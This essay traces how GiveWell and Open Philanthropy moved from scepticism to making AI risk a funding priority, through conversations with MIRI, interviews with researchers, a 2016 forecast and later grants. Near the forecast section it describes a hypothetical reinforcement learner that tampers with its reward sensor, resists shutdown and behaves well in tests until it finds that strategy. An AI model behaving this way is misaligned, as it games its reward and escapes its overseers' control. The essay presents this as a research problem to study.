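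Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to use a learned component, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and the component only supplied beliefs about the world. He wanted rigour in the parts that choose actions, and most of all in any part that rewrites the system's own code, where one error could permanently change its goals. This was a real concession to machine learning, but it is less reassuring today because in current AI agents a single network typically both interprets the world and chooses actions.

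They also argued about testing. Yudkowsky said that after 1,000 successful trials under identical conditions, he would trust that the chance of failure on the next one was below 1 in 1,000. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, puts it at (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 2), or 1 in 1,002. But the calculation doesn't apply to a machine that becomes superintelligent, because the conditions are no longer those of the trials. Yudkowsky doubted that testing could establish even a 90% chance of success.

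Steinhardt replied that a system which blindly repeated whatever had worked before would probably not function at all, and that the brain has no single small core whose failure ruins every decision. Muehlhauser compared the job to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers prove some properties, test others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt thought Mars was too easy a case because there is so little there. The two agreed that a superintelligence would take far more work than a rover, and that formal proof would be only part of that work.

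Neither of Karnofsky's two explanations therefore fits Amodei and Steinhardt well. They knew machine learning and had looked at MIRI's case. They objected to how MIRI wanted to make AI safe, but neither argued that making it safe was unnecessary.

### The January 2014 conversation and the emails

Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky again on 16 January 2014, and the edited transcript is titled *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014). At first they meant different things by "existential risk". Karnofsky took it to mean something that would kill everyone more or less at once, while Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky meant anything that would leave humanity far short of its potential, for example by preventing it from ever colonising space.

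Karnofsky preferred to talk about global catastrophes in general. He said nobody really knew why living standards had taken off with the Industrial Revolution, so a civilisation that fell back might not recover. Yudkowsky answered that an event with a 90% chance of ending humanity's prospects matters 90 times as much as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought the estimates were too rough to support such distinctions. Both thought that if climate change caused extinction, it would do so indirectly, for example through a war. Yudkowsky thought AI was different because it could break with current trends altogether.

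Karnofsky's summary in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) also covers the problem behind Pascal's mugging, which is how to choose between pictures of the world when the stakes are far larger in one of them. For example, a hypothetical donor might be 99% sure of a sober picture and assign a 1% probability to a wild one.

| | Good done if the sober picture is right (99%) | Good done if the wild picture is right (1%) | Expected good |
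| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malaria nets | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI safety | 1 | 1,000,000 | About 10,001 |

If the donor multiplies, AI safety gets all the money, but if the donor divides the money among the pictures in proportion to their probabilities, nets get 99%. All three men agreed that simply multiplying was not the best method, but every explicit alternative they discussed also had problems.

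So Karnofsky and MIRI did not disagree about Pascal's mugging. MIRI's representatives had told him so in 2011, and in 2016 he acknowledged that MIRI had "consistently opposed" such arguments, though for some time he had considered them his main disagreement with most of its supporters. In January he directed the complaint at those supporters. Many had read "Astronomical Waste", an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about the vast number of future lives at stake, and had concluded that existential risk was the top priority without asking whether other people were already working on it. Yudkowsky agreed with the objection and offered to make a joint statement.

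Earlier in the conversation, Yudkowsky had asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he funded work on risks like bioterrorism, nanotechnology and AI. Karnofsky said it was less than Good Ventures, Cari Tuna's foundation, already had. This was a clear change from 2012, when he had advised donors to put their money aside and wait. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about AI itself. When Yudkowsky asked whether their different pictures of how AI would develop explained the whole disagreement, Karnofsky said it was possible.

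In emails over the next months, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) cleared up another misunderstanding. Karnofsky said he had no idea how likely humanity was to colonise the stars, and would not even say whether the probability was above or below 10⁻¹⁰. He still thought a donor who cared about future people could be right to buy malaria nets. Yudkowsky thought it wildly unreasonable to expect the charity that saved the most lives now to also be the best one for the far future. Karnofsky said he actually meant that donors who had studied only one of the two fields should give where they understood what they were doing. If a dentist who knew nothing about Africa wanted to spend a week helping it, Karnofsky would probably tell the dentist to spend the week on dentistry.

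Yudkowsky thought this was far more reasonable, but he warned against letting uncertainty justify inaction. He said that in 2009 he had doubted that any plan by economists could help the economy, because their models seemed so poor. He now believed that another Great Depression would have followed if the American authorities had given up for that reason.

Karnofsky proposed to write up his views on the far future, and did so in a 2014 post that Coefficient Giving still hosts. He broadly accepted that most of GiveWell's impact might come through future generations, but gave only limited weight to Bostrom's argument from the number of people who could live in the future. He also did not think that valuing the far future clearly meant donors should concentrate on catastrophes. Beckstead (2014) said in *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* that one can put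 the long run first without believing that creating a life is as good as saving one.

In the emails, Muehlhauser also gave a good explanation of why academics might ignore a sound argument. He said outsiders have little time, so they check whether accomplished academics agree with MIRI, whether its researchers have the usual credentials, and whether it submits its work to peer review. MIRI mostly failed these tests, so academics didn't study its arguments in detail, and Yudkowsky couldn't learn much from their disagreement. Karnofsky agreed. He thought that to rate MIRI an outstanding place to donate, one generally had to know its staff very well or make a serious effort to get the best critiques from people who knew AI. GiveWell tried to get those critiques through its interviews.

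### What four researchers said

Berger and Steinhardt interviewed Tom Mitchell, chair of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he thought advanced AI was "probably not a significant concern" for the next 20 to 40 years. He was more worried about computer viruses, and privacy and ownership rules that kept useful data out of reach. He argued that criminals profit from viruses, while researchers have little reason to build an AI that threatens society.

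That deals with deliberate harm better than with accidents, and Mitchell could imagine an accident in the very long run. Programs like his own Never-Ending Language Learner interacted with the world only passively, but there was interest in letting them send emails or host web pages. So far, people could mostly follow the programs' decisions, but they might not be able to later. He believed researchers should give this at least a little thought.

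Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, spoke to the same two interviewers nine days later and gave nearly the opposite answer. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he said the risks needed attention now, because progress had sped up and even small improvements in algorithms could be worth billions of dollars. He said nobody knew how to write a utility function that an AI could safely maximise. Training it with rewards didn't avoid the problem, since somebody still had to define when it earned one.

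Russell also answered Karnofsky's question more directly than anyone else. He said his colleagues associated the subject with science fiction, took it as an attack on their field, had more immediate problems to work on, and lacked a technical framework for studying it. He suggested a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen researchers, then a few years to publish a framework and get some useful results. He thought government science funders were unlikely to pay for the research before then.

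Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, whom Mitchell had recommended, talked to Berger alone. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he did not rule out a chain reaction of self-improvement but saw no evidence that it was likely. He pointed out that learning systems ran out of memory. CALO, a military-funded assistant he had worked on, filled its disks in about a week, and Siri, which came out of that project, was clearly no danger. His point about memory is a weak argument about the future, because hardly anyone was trying to remove that engineering limit. He also doubted that there was much money in AGI, and he has turned out to be badly wrong.

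He was more worried about crime, such as malware that mutates or bots that spread false stories to move share prices. But he favoured safety research, and he expected grants to attract academics to it. His own work was on machines that detect the limits of their competence, and he wanted machines that could identify decisions hard enough to refer to a person.

All three men mentioned a panel on the long-term future of AI that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had convened for the field's main professional association. Russell recalled its main conclusion was that the technology was too distant to worry about. Dietterich, who had sat on the panel, said that it had produced few concrete results and that the questions needed much more investigation.

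Beckstead, by then at Open Philanthropy, interviewed Paul Christiano, a Berkeley PhD student, on 2 May 2015. Christiano had already worked with MIRI, so he could not represent the researchers who ignored it. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015) summarizes, in one page, his views on what a funder should do. Christiano thought faster AI progress might leave society less prepared, but AI might also help with other existential risks, and he was highly uncertain about the overall effect. He was more confident that a safety-minded funder would probably reduce the risk by entering the field, even if some of its grants sped up AI.

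| | When to act | Loss of control | Useful work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mitchell | Probably no significant concern for 20 to 40 years | Possible by accident in the very long run | Some thought about how to respond to problems |
| Russell | Now | A serious risk, because nobody can specify acceptable goals | A technical framework, then funded research |
| Dietterich | Now for crime and product safety | Runaway improvement possible, but no evidence for it | Limits on autonomy, expert meetings, grants |
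| Christiano | No date given | A risk that research can reduce | More talented researchers |

They differed most about timing. Yet neither Mitchell nor Dietterich argued that preparation was pointless, which is roughly what "justified confidence" would require. Both had other priorities and gave short reasons for not worrying.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

GiveWell also talked to people at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), Shulman, a research associate there, told Berger and a colleague that AI was a larger existential risk than nuclear war or similar disasters. He argued that a nuclear winter becomes less deadly with time and lets survivors recover, while a hostile AI would grow more capable. He also warned that people who believe such risks are large are more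 likely to write about them, which makes the published arguments a poor guide to what sceptical computer scientists think.

In *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, Beckstead (2014) asked FHI's manager about the institute's funding. Beckstead had not yet joined Open Philanthropy, and he disclosed that he worked for FHI and might have been lenient with it. The institute had 12 staff and an annual budget of about £700,000. More than 80% of the money came from industry and academic funders, through two projects due to end in 2015 and 2016. Only Bostrom and one colleague could work almost entirely on what they thought most important. FHI had once found four highly qualified applicants for a post but could fund only one.

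Ó hÉigeartaigh also credited FHI's efforts to raise awareness with getting Stuart Russell involved. Russell was by then an adviser to the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn had co-founded. His endorsement still counts, because he was a leading expert and could judge the arguments for himself, but he did not discover the problem independently.

Bostrom gave his advice a year later, two days after Christiano. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), he recommended funding capable people over particular projects. He also recommended funding work on problems that would arise only with human-level AI, since other funders would neglect them. He thought that adding 100 talented people to AI safety and 100 to AI development would reduce existential risk on balance, even if faster AI development were itself harmful. If safety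 had 50 people and development had 10,000 (invented figures), the additions would triple the safety field and expand development by 1%.

### The 2015 shallow investigation

Open Philanthropy paused its inquiry to wait for a conference on AI risk in January 2015, and afterwards published *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy thought it plausible that machines would do many or all human cognitive tasks this century. The two main dangers it described were that people might use AI as a weapon or for social control, and that they might lose control of an agent with a badly chosen goal. One of Bostrom's examples of the second was an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics.

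Open Philanthropy was highly uncertain about when advanced AI would arrive, how fast AI would overtake people, and whether agents would come before other kinds of advanced AI. It concluded that this uncertainty and the enormous stakes together favoured preparing. It thought regulation would be premature and admitted that early research might prove redundant.

Several of these judgments came from its two scientific advisers. Amodei, who then worked at the Chinese company Baidu's Silicon Valley AI lab, was the main source for the section on war and surveillance. He suggested that one country's fear of another's military AI could upset nuclear deterrence, and that this might be among the most serious and least studied risks. He was also cited for the view that work done at the time could leave the world better prepared. Steinhardt had argued that people might lose the ability to understand or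 intervene in complex automated systems, and that machine learning had made more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring goals. Both men recommended research on learning human values, making systems easier to understand, and getting them to recognise when they might be wrong.

The two advisers were sensible choices, but relying on them narrowed the inquiry. Steinhardt had helped to interview Mitchell and Russell, and then supplied part of the analysis. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy (2015) consulted both advisers again, along with the researcher Chris Olah, about machine learning. That August it asked Steinhardt which computer security problems might need decades of work before advanced AI arrived.

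On Karnofsky's question, the investigation reported "fairly extensive attempts" to find sophisticated arguments against preparing. Staff had approached senior computer scientists and read an online debate about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but found the arguments largely unconvincing. They also discussed an open letter on AI research signed by many prominent researchers. They reasoned that if the signatories meant to support work on loss of control, that was a reason to take the problem seriously, and if not, their signing suggested they weren't paying attention, which was also concerning. This reasoning makes it hard for anything the field does, short of an explicit disclaimer, to count against the worry.

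Three published interviews with senior AI researchers can't rule out a good counterargument. If 30% of the field had one, three researchers picked at random would all lack it about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), and GiveWell did not pick at random. The interviews are better evidence against Karnofsky's earlier theory that the field was silent because a counterargument was already well known. If it had been, Mitchell and Dietterich should have been able to give it when asked, but neither did.

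Open Philanthropy had talked to more people than this, but said that "not all notes are public", so outsiders can't check whether anyone else did better. GiveWell's staff still disagreed after the interviews. Berger had taken part in all three and was still inclined that June to defer to the majority of researchers. Karnofsky, who hadn't taken part in any, guessed that most researchers had not looked into the question.

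## The 2016 decision to make AI risk a priority

In June 2014, shortly before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, Karnofsky guessed that most AI researchers had not looked into the risks. He had skimmed the book and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's September 2016 account that he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it got a lot of praise, including from public figures, and Stuart Russell agreed there was a "value alignment problem", the difficulty of giving a powerful AI goals that match human values. Karnofsky found the criticisms he read unconvincing, and noticed that no AI researcher was using Karnofsky's own argument about tools and agents. His friends in the field gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

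The last observation is probably the most important, because people cannot have a strong answer to an argument they have never heard. Reports from the January 2015 conference of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run nonprofit, convinced him that researchers had no strong counterargument, though he did not consider the open letter that followed a clear endorsement of Bostrom. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. The risks mixed technical and social questions and belonged to no particular branch of computer science, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

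This makes the silence of experts much weaker evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sound argument persuades half of the researchers who study it, each independently of the others. If 20 researchers have studied it, the chance that none endorses it is about one in a million (0.5²⁰), so silence is strong evidence against the argument. If only two have, the chance is one in four, and an outsider can infer little from silence. This removes an objection to MIRI's argument but adds nothing in its favour.

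Karnofsky had also become less suspicious of speculative projects in general. In 2007 he believed that people rarely achieve much without "feedback loops", meaning repeatedly trying something and adjusting it. But when GiveWell studied the history of philanthropy, he was surprised by how many large successes had come from foundations with few feedback loops.

### The steps of 2015

Open Philanthropy listed AI as a priority within its work on catastrophic risks in March 2015. Karnofsky was still unsure about the choice, because the events that had convinced him might have convinced other donors too. Elon Musk had just promised FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and FLI planned to give out about $6 million of it in a first round.

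According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Howie Lempel, its programme officer for catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with Amodei's help. They decided that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the combined total, which let FLI fund every proposal its panel had judged to be among the strongest. There were nearly 300 applicants and 37 winning projects. Russell, Dietterich and Christiano, three of the four researchers interviewed in 2014 and 2015, led winning projects, and MIRI also got a grant.

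Open Philanthropy was pleased with the results but complained that FLI's early estimate of the number of very strong proposals had been too high. It also found deep learning somewhat under-represented, possibly because some good applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy's staff disclosed many personal ties. Beckstead, who took part in the decision, was a friend and former colleague of Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute, who helped run the competition. One applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy.

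Later that year Open Philanthropy hired Dewey on contract to survey the whole field, and he later became its programme officer for AI risk. By 2016 its staff knew of only a few organisations devoted to reducing the risks. Most had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and few of their people had much experience in mainstream AI research. Karnofsky had worried that the field was no longer neglected, but Musk had since turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit lab, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder on that scale.

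### The forecast

His view of when advanced AI might arrive also changed a lot during 2015. On 6 May 2016 he explained it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which introduced the term "transformative AI". Roughly, this means AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

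- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that then drives such a change.
- It can do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of hiring people.
- It drives the change directly, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The term is broader than AGI, because an AI that is superhuman at a few kinds of research could qualify even if it lacked many human abilities.

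Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce an estimate of at least 1%.

Karnofsky gave surveys of experts little weight. The best one he knew asked when there would be a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that people had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, whom he described as close friends. With three other early-career researchers, they were drafting a list of "core open problems", types of reasoning that people can do and AI could not. Karnofsky would have lowered his estimate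 if the list had been longer and more varied, but it looked as if extensions of deep learning might solve many of the problems. Deep learning had already helped to cut the error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015. (A trained human got 5.1%.) He thought that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough.

Outsiders could check this part of the argument least because the list was unpublished, and Karnofsky admitted that he didn't expect to convince them. But the bet on deep learning has turned out well, and he was right to give it more weight than a survey of quick guesses.

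He also explained that this was not a Pascal's mugging, because he had investigated the question and could have arrived at a lower number. He did not give every strange claim about the future a 10% chance. He put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less.

### From the forecast to the priority

Open Philanthropy chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much good extra work can do). Karnofsky thought AI's importance came mainly from the dangers of misuse and loss of control, both described in the 2015 investigation. He did not think a catastrophic accident was especially likely, because he expected people to take precautions. But in his second post that May, written for Open Philanthropy, he argued that the stakes were far higher than those of any American policy issue Open Philanthropy had studied,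 which more than made up for AI having only a 10% chance of mattering within 20 years.

He didn't turn this into a calculation, but the structure is simple. Suppose that transformative AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone if it arrives, and that a funder's work removes 1% of that danger. Both figures are invented. With about 7.4 billion people alive in 2016, the expected number of lives saved is

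0.10 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 7.4 billion = 370,000.

With the more robust 1% forecast, the figure falls to 37,000, which might still justify a large programme. But if the work removes only a millionth of the danger, even the 10% forecast gives 37 lives. The forecast therefore supports the priority only if the work has a reasonable chance of helping. Karnofsky had been unable to name a minimum for that chance in 2010, and in 2016 he named one only for the chance that the technology would arrive.

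The case therefore depended heavily on tractability, which he acknowledged had long been his biggest reservation. He used to think that AI would change too much for early technical work to be relevant. The new forecast weakened this argument, because methods are more likely to carry over if transformative AI is less than 20 years away. He had also learned of specific problems that researchers could start on. One involved reinforcement learning, which DeepMind had used to train a system to play Atari games with the score as its reward. A far more capable system with access to the real world might tamper with its reward sensor to make it always report the maximum, and then avoid being shut down. It might also behave perfectly in tests, because it would not yet have found this strategy. The research problem is to design a system that pursues the intended goal rather than the signal that stands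 in for it.

Karnofsky also thought the 20-year window suited philanthropy, because funders often need that long to build up a field. If the chance of transformative AI by 2036 had been negligible, he would still have funded the cause, but with less urgency.

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky proposed to commit mostly senior staff time, which was scarcer than money at Open Philanthropy. Few projects were ready to fund, and he wasn't sure the staff would find any large ones that year. They would talk to researchers, look for technical problems worth paying people to study, and review their progress in about a year. This was a fairly cautious way to act on a speculative forecast, since they could stop before spending much.

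### The 25 confidential conversations

Before announcing the priority, Open Philanthropy's staff sought feedback on their plans from AI researchers they didn't know well, and made a particular effort to find sceptics. They requested 35 conversations and held 25. About three-fourths were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs, and the rest with students and junior researchers.

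The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the risks, and those who had views generally supported the plans. Karnofsky said this made the staff slightly more positive about the cause. A slight change seems right, because if the silence of people who haven't studied a question is weak evidence, so is their friendly reaction in a short conversation.

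Another problem is that a few prominent researchers who the staff thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk, though a couple of highly sceptical ones did take part. If "a couple" means two, strong sceptics made up 8% of the 25. If all ten people missing from the list were also strong sceptics, the share would be 12 out of 35, or 34%. That is an extreme assumption, but outsiders can't narrow the range, because the conversations were confidential and Open Philanthropy published only general notes that didn't attribute views to anyone.

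### Karnofsky's reservations and an outside criticism

Karnofsky worried that he was in an "echo chamber", with his closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing his views. By September he had added that he shared a house with Beckstead, and he thought his changing social circle had played a minor part in changing his mind. He answered that it would be foolish to ignore what well-informed people told him just because they were friends, and that he was also seeking outside opinions. The first point is fair, but the second depends on how well 25 short conversations could correct for years of detailed ones with the same few people.

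He also feared that drawing attention to the risks would lead to premature regulation, which he thought would probably do more harm than good at the time. But he believed this danger already existed, because the media had covered the subject widely and sometimes exaggerated it. Funding careful analysis of whether governments should act might therefore help, even if the analysts concluded that governments shouldn't.

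He answered the worry that early work would prove futile by saying it could still train people who would be useful later. This is plausible, but it makes the programme hard to judge, because even a project that fails completely can count as having helped build the field.

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe the same network from outside. They trace it first to a small community around MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, few of whose members had technical backgrounds in AI, and later to effective altruism. They link this shared culture to other scholars' complaint that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". Open Philanthropy became the field's main funder, with $330 million in grants by 2023, and they say this money let it spread its own strategy and ideology.

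This goes further than Karnofsky's worry about his own judgement. If a funder pays for most of a field, later agreement within the field is poor evidence that the funder was right. But the network has plenty of internal disputes. Campos and Schiff describe one over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics said the grant had sped up dangerous technology, while defenders said that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over safety.

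### The grant to MIRI

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's work shows that it could prioritize AI risk without accepting MIRI's approach to it. MIRI submitted five recent papers or results, most of them on how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that are impractical to check. Four advisers, Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei, reviewed the four written papers, with two advisers reading each one. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss the agenda, papers and reviews.

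The reviewers were not impressed with MIRI's research. One paper stood out as technically strong, but Open Philanthropy's staff said MIRI's total output was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The staff tentatively judged that MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research they might fund. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they lacked the time for enough discussion. If so, a donor could not learn much about MIRI's progress from the reviews, but Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to them.

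The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, the scenario that had made AI risk urgent for Karnofsky.

Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000 rather than $1.5 million a year for two years. It wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the value alignment problem and to support researchers who thought differently from the rest of the field. It was also unsure of its verdict, since Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) dates the award to August. MIRI (2016) announced it on 6 September as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) records a renewal of $3.75 million over three years,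 two and a half times as much per year.

### Ten years into the forecast

The 20-year window runs until 2036. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy still recommended the 2016 post to readers, but stressed that it had no institutional view and that its staff often disagreed. On 18 November 2025 it became Coefficient Giving, a name it linked to its plans to work with many more donors, and it still chooses causes by the same three criteria (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

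In the funder's view, transformative AI had not arrived by 2026, which on a simple model should have lowered the estimate. If a 10% chance is spread evenly over 20 years and nothing happens in the first ten, the chance for the remaining ten is 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. But the evidence from AI progress has supported a higher one. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work wrote that transformative AI might come within the next few years, and that the people who had taken this possibility seriously were looking increasingly correct. If it does come by 2036, Karnofsky's 10% minimum will look too low rather than too high, though that won't prove what the right figure was in 2016.

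In 2014, Alexander Berger was inclined to defer to AI researchers who were not worried about the risk. He is now chief executive of Coefficient Giving, and in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) he wrote that he had at first doubted that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He also wrote that he was struck by how much more accurate the people with short timelines had been than he was.

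AI giving has risen dramatically in 2026, though he also warned in March that it might not. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Later in 2026, it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. One of its teams plans specifically for transformative AI arriving within a few years.

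Other funders have become more important too. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists expected 2026 giving of $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. The cause is much less neglected than it was in 2016. However, Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and its main constraint is still staff time.
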